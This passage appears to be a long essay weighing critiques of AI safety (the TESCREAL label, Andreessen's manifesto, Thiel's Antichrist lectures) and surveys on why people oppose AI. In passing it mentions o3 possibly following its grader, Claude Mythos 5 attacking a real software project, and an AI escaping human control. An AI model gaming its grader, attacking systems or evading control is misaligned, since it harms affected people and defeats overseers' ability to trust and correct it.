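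As for the old prejudices, Bostrom wrote to an Extropian mailing list in 1996 that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and called the message disgusting, though critics thought he had not clearly withdrawn the claim. The message was ugly, but to show that such attitudes are widespread among the thousands of people who now build AI, Gebru and Torres would need evidence about those people, not quotations from a few prominent transhumanists.

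In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan thinks the label TESCREAL is useful to outsiders because it captures assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligent life should spread to the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that people should vote for their rulers. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held all of them. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animals are not part of the movement.

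Two of the best-known people who warn about AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, don't come from the bundle. Gebru acknowledges this, and Torres remembers that it was hard to interest them in superintelligence. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and wonders whether scientists like to feel important. They may, but when two experts resist an idea for years and then accept it even though doing so does some harm to the reputation of their own field, that is at least slight evidence for the idea.

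### Whether the origins matter

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also invented the statistical measure of correlation. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, also eugenicists, developed many of the tests scientists still use to check whether a vaccine works. Gebru's best-known study, with Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial programs mistook the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of photographs, and of lighter-skinned men in at most 0.8%. The role of eugenicists in founding statistics is no reason to doubt that comparison. Likewise, whether o3 follows its grader should be judged by the experiment, not by who first worried about it. *Against TESCREALISM* adds that a critic can discredit any view by inventing a group that contains it and several bad ones.

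Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is more relevant. According to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, he announced in 1996 that computers would overtake humanity in 2021. He also expected nanotechnology to destroy everyone by 2010. These failed predictions are a good reason not to trust his dates. But The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, and his argument about training and goals has to be judged separately from him.

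Häggström calls the paper's method "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that machines smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but the paper left out his last 14 words, in which he added that these problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". That is a bad omission, because it makes Hinton seem to dismiss bias and discrimination when he had ranked them as less serious.

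Häggström concedes to Torres that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and went on racing to develop AI. But he thinks AI ethicists and safety researchers should be natural allies against those who oppose any limits on AI development, and he regrets that they often end up on opposite sides. In a public debate in June 2023, for example, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell joined Yann LeCun, who opposes slowing AI down, against Bengio and Tegmark.

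He suggests that some ethicists dismiss existential risk because they see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and can't easily make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He admits that this is speculation. Even if it is true, it explains only the ethicists' motives and is no evidence about AI, a weakness his essay shares with the paper.

In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres in effect answers this by saying that the framework is meant to explain the root causes of the race to AGI, while other critics study its consequences. On that reading, the framework does not have to refute the technical argument, and Torres does think AGI is dangerous enough to stop. Motives matter a great deal to other questions, such as who should decide that a machine is safe and what they will do with it afterwards. Torres predicts that safety researchers who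 now want to slow down will rejoin the race once they believe they have solved alignment. Many of them would, and would say that they wanted to solve alignment so that AGI could be built.

Torres also objects to the way longtermists reason. Torres left the movement partly after reading about utopian movements that became violent, and argues that almost any means can seem justified when the goal is paradise for trillions of people. Brennan replies that longtermists debate such cases mostly as puzzles, and that their main careers organisation advises against harmful jobs. Bankman-Fried's fraud is awkward for this defence, although effective altruists condemned it.

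Gebru and Torres also make an argument in the paper that doesn't depend on history. They argue that an engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because its task is known, but nobody can write such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute came to a similar conclusion from the safety side in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), which called for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI.

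### Andreessen's list of enemies

Marc Andreessen's firm invests in many technology companies, and Truthdig reports that his Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList". He nevertheless regards the idea of existential risk as an enemy. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Andreessen thinks only technology can keep making people richer, because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He also argues that the public gets most of the benefit, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create. He writes that all this has happened "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

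He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He includes "tech ethics", "sustainability" and the precautionary principle, which he says would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire.

Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing Germany's nuclear plants led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because power stations burned more coal. Those deaths are a serious argument against applying the precautionary principle carelessly. But Andreessen is wrong that opponents of nuclear power invented the principle, which historians usually trace to West German clean-air policy.

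He makes the same argument more heatedly about AI. He says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have had a powerful case if he had stopped at the medical benefits and left out the enemies.

Bostrom's 2026 calculation weighs the people who die while others wait for AI against the chance that AI kills everybody. Andreessen also counts those deaths, but in effect puts that chance at zero. His manifesto's only support for this is a declaration that people are, and always will be, the masters of technology, which safety researchers doubt. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees.

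Andreessen had given a reason four months earlier in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. But the safety argument never relied on AI wanting things in that sense. An AI does not need to be alive to attack a target, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked a real software project.

The manifesto also borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, who expected technology and markets to escape human control and rather welcomed the prospect. Land wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Andreessen keeps Land's idea of a self-accelerating machine but asserts that it serves humans.

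### Thiel on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the charge of Luddism a religious form. In September and October 2025 he delivered four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, will rule the world shortly before its end. In recordings obtained by newspapers, Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today he would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

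Thiel helped to create the AI safety movement he now fears. His foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1 million, and Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her that Thiel had urged people at an effective altruism conference to save the world by working on AI.

Thiel does not deny that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy humanity, but he worries about what frightened people will accept to be safe. No country can control these dangers alone, so people may ask for a power that can control them everywhere. He likes to cite *One World or None*, a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, whose title presents the choice as world government or destruction. A world government strong enough to close every dangerous laboratory could do almost anything else it liked, and nobody could flee from it or defeat it from outside. Thiel connects this with Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians,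 where people are saying "peace and safety" just before destruction comes. In his account, the modern Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it.

An atheist can take much of this seriously, since permanent tyranny would be terrible whoever was in charge. Thiel also has some evidence. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered how to protect a world in which almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction. He described a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, so that officials could step in if somebody began to build such a weapon. Bostrom was exploring the idea, not campaigning for it, but trying to prevent catastrophe can lead to such measures. The AI treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want is much milder, though its ban on research into efficient training would stop some science.

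Thiel's theology is weaker. In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" appears only in two letters attributed to John, which use it for people who deny that Jesus is the Christ. The letters say that many such people have already come, and neither mentions science or invention. Thiel also emphasizes a mysterious power in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds back the "man of lawlessness". Augustine, writing about the passage in the fifth century, admitted that he did not know what Paul meant.

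Thiel's interest in this restraining power owes a good deal to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who has known Thiel since the 1990s, has long criticised Schmitt's use of the idea. He objects that such a power holds back violence only with violence, so it can't bring the peace that Christians hope for. Paul's line about "peace and safety" also fits Yudkowsky poorly, because it describes people who believe they are safe, and he has been warning people for twenty years that they are in danger. Paul Kingsnorth, another Christian who has thought about the Antichrist and AI, is more inclined than Thiel to suspect the machine.

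Safety researchers can reply that they have worried about permanent tyranny all along. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a repressive world regime among the existential risks. A race to superintelligence might also be the quickest route to such a regime, because a government or company that controlled a superintelligence would have little to fear from rivals. If nobody controlled it, the machine might rule instead. Inspection also doesn't require a world state. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the 1960s, and the countries they visit still govern themselves. In June 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat, a Catholic, asked Thiel whether the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance tools useful. Thiel said he did not think that was what he was building.

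### A transhumanist who wants a halt

Both charges fit Yudkowsky better than they fit most of his colleagues. He still supports nearly every technology except AI and research that makes germs more dangerous. Even when he called in Time for a worldwide halt on AI, he said he might allow an exception for AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Truthdig accuses him and Soares of using "AI safety" to hide a transhumanist agenda. They do have such an agenda, but they are open about it, and suggest using genetic engineering to produce people clever enough to solve alignment.

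On AI itself, Yudkowsky asks for as much as any neo-Luddite. Glendinning wanted to dismantle computers but had no plan to force anyone to do it, whereas Yudkowsky would have governments bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Most safety researchers ask for less. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a split between Yudkowsky's institute, which thinks the public will respond to a blunt message, and "incrementalists", who prefer to stay on good terms with industry and government.

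The word "Luddite" has still affected AI safety researchers. Häggström recalls that, until about 2022, they hardly dared to discuss slowing AI down because they were afraid of sounding like Luddites. That fear lost them several years in which they might have worked out how a slowdown could function.

Torres is much closer to the neo-Luddites. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has urged people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan allows that Torres may have put this too strongly, but asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care if people gave up trying to control nature. Torres and Yudkowsky could support the same moratorium, but if researchers then solved alignment, Yudkowsky would want to build the machine he dreamed of in 1996 and Torres would still try to stop him.

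## Experiments on why people oppose AI

Gebru and Torres judged the motives of thousands of AI developers mainly from the writings of a few prominent ones. The evidence about the motives of people who oppose AI is better, because psychologists have questioned large samples of ordinary Americans. They wanted to know whether opponents weigh AI's risks against its benefits, as most safety researchers do, or reject it on principle, as Leon Kass rejected cloning.

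### The moralization study

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues report four studies in a preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first measured the moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 (69,890 headlines, according to *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, a summary on the blog Marginal Revolution). AI attracted slightly more moral language than vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

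Headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks. A story about a fraudster who clones voices will contain words of blame even if its readers don't oppose AI. The researchers therefore asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed each use.

The researchers tested whether this opposition was insensitive to consequences. One of them, Yoel Inbar, had helped run a similar study of genetically modified food in 2016. Adapted to AI, its key statement would read roughly: "AI legal tools should be prohibited, however great the benefits and however small the risks."

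Suppose two people oppose AI legal tools. One has read that the tools invent court cases. She should disagree with the statement, because she would accept a tool that never invented any. The other thinks that anyone in legal trouble deserves help from a human being, so he agrees with it. The researchers also looked for two related signs of a moral objection, quantity insensitivity and universalism. Quantity insensitivity is the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot. Universalism is the view that something would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

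Most opponents showed all three signs. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI and found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for only three of them: art, companions and legal tools.

These majorities are shares of the opponents, who were a minority of the people questioned. If 60% of the opponents of the least popular use objected on principle, they would make up about 26% of everyone questioned. For the most popular use, the figure would be under 4%. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral*, a survey of 1,000 people in early 2025, also found few extreme views. In that survey, 39% called AI neither moral nor immoral, 25% leaned towards moral and 36% leaned towards immoral, including 8% who called it extremely immoral.

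### One feeling or one shared reason

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single underlying score explained people's answers better than separate attitudes to each use of AI. Someone who condemned AI art, for example, tended to condemn AI legal tools as well. The researchers concluded that a general moral feeling comes first and people find reasons for it afterwards. Opponents typically gave practical reasons. The Marginal Revolution summary suggests that you're "watching someone feel" when they offer three such reasons and each fails.

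That conclusion goes too far. An illustrator who believes that AI companies took her pictures without permission has one reason to oppose everything those companies sell, and a single score would summarize her answers just as well. People can also have several reasons at once. An opponent of the death penalty who learns that wrongful convictions are rarer than he thought will still oppose it if he also believes that the state should not kill.

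The last of the four studies tested whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days for a task in which using AI benefited them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation increase in moralization. Someone one standard deviation above average typically scores higher than about 84% of people.

The delay makes this finding more convincing, because people answered the survey before they had seen the task and so could not have been justifying their behaviour in it. But people who are bad at using AI may both avoid it and disapprove of it, so the moral attitude need not be the cause. The drop is also smaller than absolute opposition would produce, since someone who thinks using AI is wrong whatever the benefits should not use it at all. However, a person might condemn AI art but not the use of AI for this task.

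### Whether people who say "never" mean it

People cannot always predict what would change their minds. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. In 1978, the year the first such baby was born, more than half said they would use the method if they needed it. Some participants may also be unable to imagine an AI companion with great benefits and almost no risks, and answer with existing products in mind.

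In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment that should give better evidence. They planned to have roughly 1,500 Americans choose between human decision-makers and AI in one of two fields, weapons or courts. The AI's results are first 1% better than the humans', then 5%, and so on up to 100%. Anyone who refuses the AI at every level is a "never-switcher".

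Participants can then double or cancel a $100 donation to an organisation that campaigns against AI in that field, but they get a 75-cent bonus only if they leave it unchanged. The researchers will carry out only one randomly chosen participant's decision. A never-switcher who would not give up 75 cents to double the donation would not seem very committed, but the amount is so small that even someone with a mild dislike of AI might give it up.

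The moralization study also has little bearing on attitudes to superintelligence, because it included no questions about it. Someone may think AI art is immoral without having considered whether an AI could escape human control, and a safety researcher may use a chatbot every day. In the poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence, some people who chose "never" for superhuman AI may object on principle, while others may doubt that anyone could ever show it to be safe.

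### Studies of risk and benefit

Other studies give more weight to ordinary calculation. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, questioned 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12 of them and ticked which of five descriptions applied:

- it is risky
- it creates benefit to someone
- it is dishonest
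- it is unnatural
- it reduces accountability.

Participants then rated how acceptable each one was, from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant had the highest average rating, at 6.01, and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons had the lowest, at 1.31.

Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variation in acceptability between the 100 items, while all five qualities together explained 91.4%. Among uses by organisations, unnaturalness, the quality closest to what Kass meant by repugnance, mattered more than risk. A use that everybody called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar one that nobody called unnatural. The corresponding difference for risk was 1.6 points.

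These percentages describe average ratings, so one person's opinion may be much harder to predict. People who already dislike a use may also tick every bad description. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the descriptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky, but hardly agreed about which were beneficial.

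Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build certain AI systems, why, and what would change their minds. Most reasoned about costs and benefits. People appealed to rules and principles most often when discussing an AI primary school teacher, in 30% of answers, and these appeals were associated with rejecting the system. One participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary". But hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. About half the answers mentioned how well the system worked, and 42% mentioned its effects on society, such as lost jobs.

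This seems to contradict the moralization study, but the difference may be largely due to wording. Mun and colleagues asked opponents to complete a sentence such as "Lawyer AI should be developed if...", which assumes some condition would satisfy them. A statement about prohibition "however great the benefits" makes it easy to refuse every condition. The same person could answer both sincerely, especially if the condition they had in mind was not a benefit or a risk.

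Surveys of military AI have a similar problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, measures principled opposition partly by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that detecting opposition based on expected results would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians. Without them, a pacifist and an engineer who expects the weapons to malfunction could give the same answer.

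In a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate a selection from 940 occupations twice, first with present AI in mind and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, or ten occupations per person. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with present AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. A small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits.

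Some people changed their answers when asked about a hypothetical AI that was cheaper and more capable. This is stronger evidence of flexibility than asking them whether their views could change. But people who still say no may not be objecting on principle. Such an AI is a greater threat to jobs, which gives labour critics a practical reason to oppose it even more. Friis and Riley partly addressed this by separately measuring whether people thought it inherently wrong to use AI in a job.

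### Whether a principled objection is a mistake

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggest that society may need to address moral concerns to benefit from AI, which treats moral objections mainly as an obstacle. The title of her later essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), is a complaint about people who hold such objections. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

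Opposing some uses of AI is reasonable even if the AI would make fewer errors than a person. Most people would not let a court convict someone in secret, even if secret trials produced slightly more accurate verdicts, because they think the court owes the defendant a public hearing. Someone who rejects AI judges may similarly think that a defendant deserves to be judged by a person who can be held accountable for the verdict, and a lower error rate does not address that objection.

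A principled objection can also depend on facts. An illustrator who believes a company trained its AI on her pictures may agree that AI art should be prohibited whatever its benefits, but she might drop the objection if the company asked permission and paid her. She would also have to reconsider if she learned that the company had never used her pictures.

The stronger argument against such objections is that acting on them may harm other people. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might lose her home without an AI tool to help her prepare her case. Anyone who would ban the tool regardless of its benefits has to explain why the principle matters more than her home. Someone who only refuses to use it himself does not have to explain this, and the behavioural task in the moralization study measured only personal refusal.

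Contrasting moral opposition with practical opposition is also misleading, because a moral objection can depend on consequences. A safety researcher who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has a serious moral objection to building it, but convincing evidence that it was safe should remove that objection. A test that counts people as moral objectors only if they would object regardless of the consequences would therefore exclude her.

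### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many labour critics and AI ethicists think safety researchers' warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) likewise argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that when people debate whether a future system might escape control, they neglect AI's use of energy and water, the treatment of workers and the ownership of data. They also describe much of the backlash against AI as a moral panic. In their view, protesters who treat many different technologies as one powerful thing help companies exaggerate what they are selling.

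Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 3,000 people from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various harms and benefits of AI.

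The headlines about existential risk increased people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which participants in every group considered more likely than an existential catastrophe.

One result did fit the complaint. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. In the third experiment, which they designed partly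 as a replication, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as support for the view that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The evidence for that view is weaker, because although reading about existential risk increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms in the first experiment, the effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction. Hoes concluded more cautiously, in an announcement from the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

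The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Luccioni and LaCroix are more concerned with public debate and government, where distraction could still occur. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for water use. However, the local votes against data centres came a year after the Statement on Superintelligence, so talk of superintelligence has not stopped people from voting on local harms.

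Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to distract them from much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They found that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.
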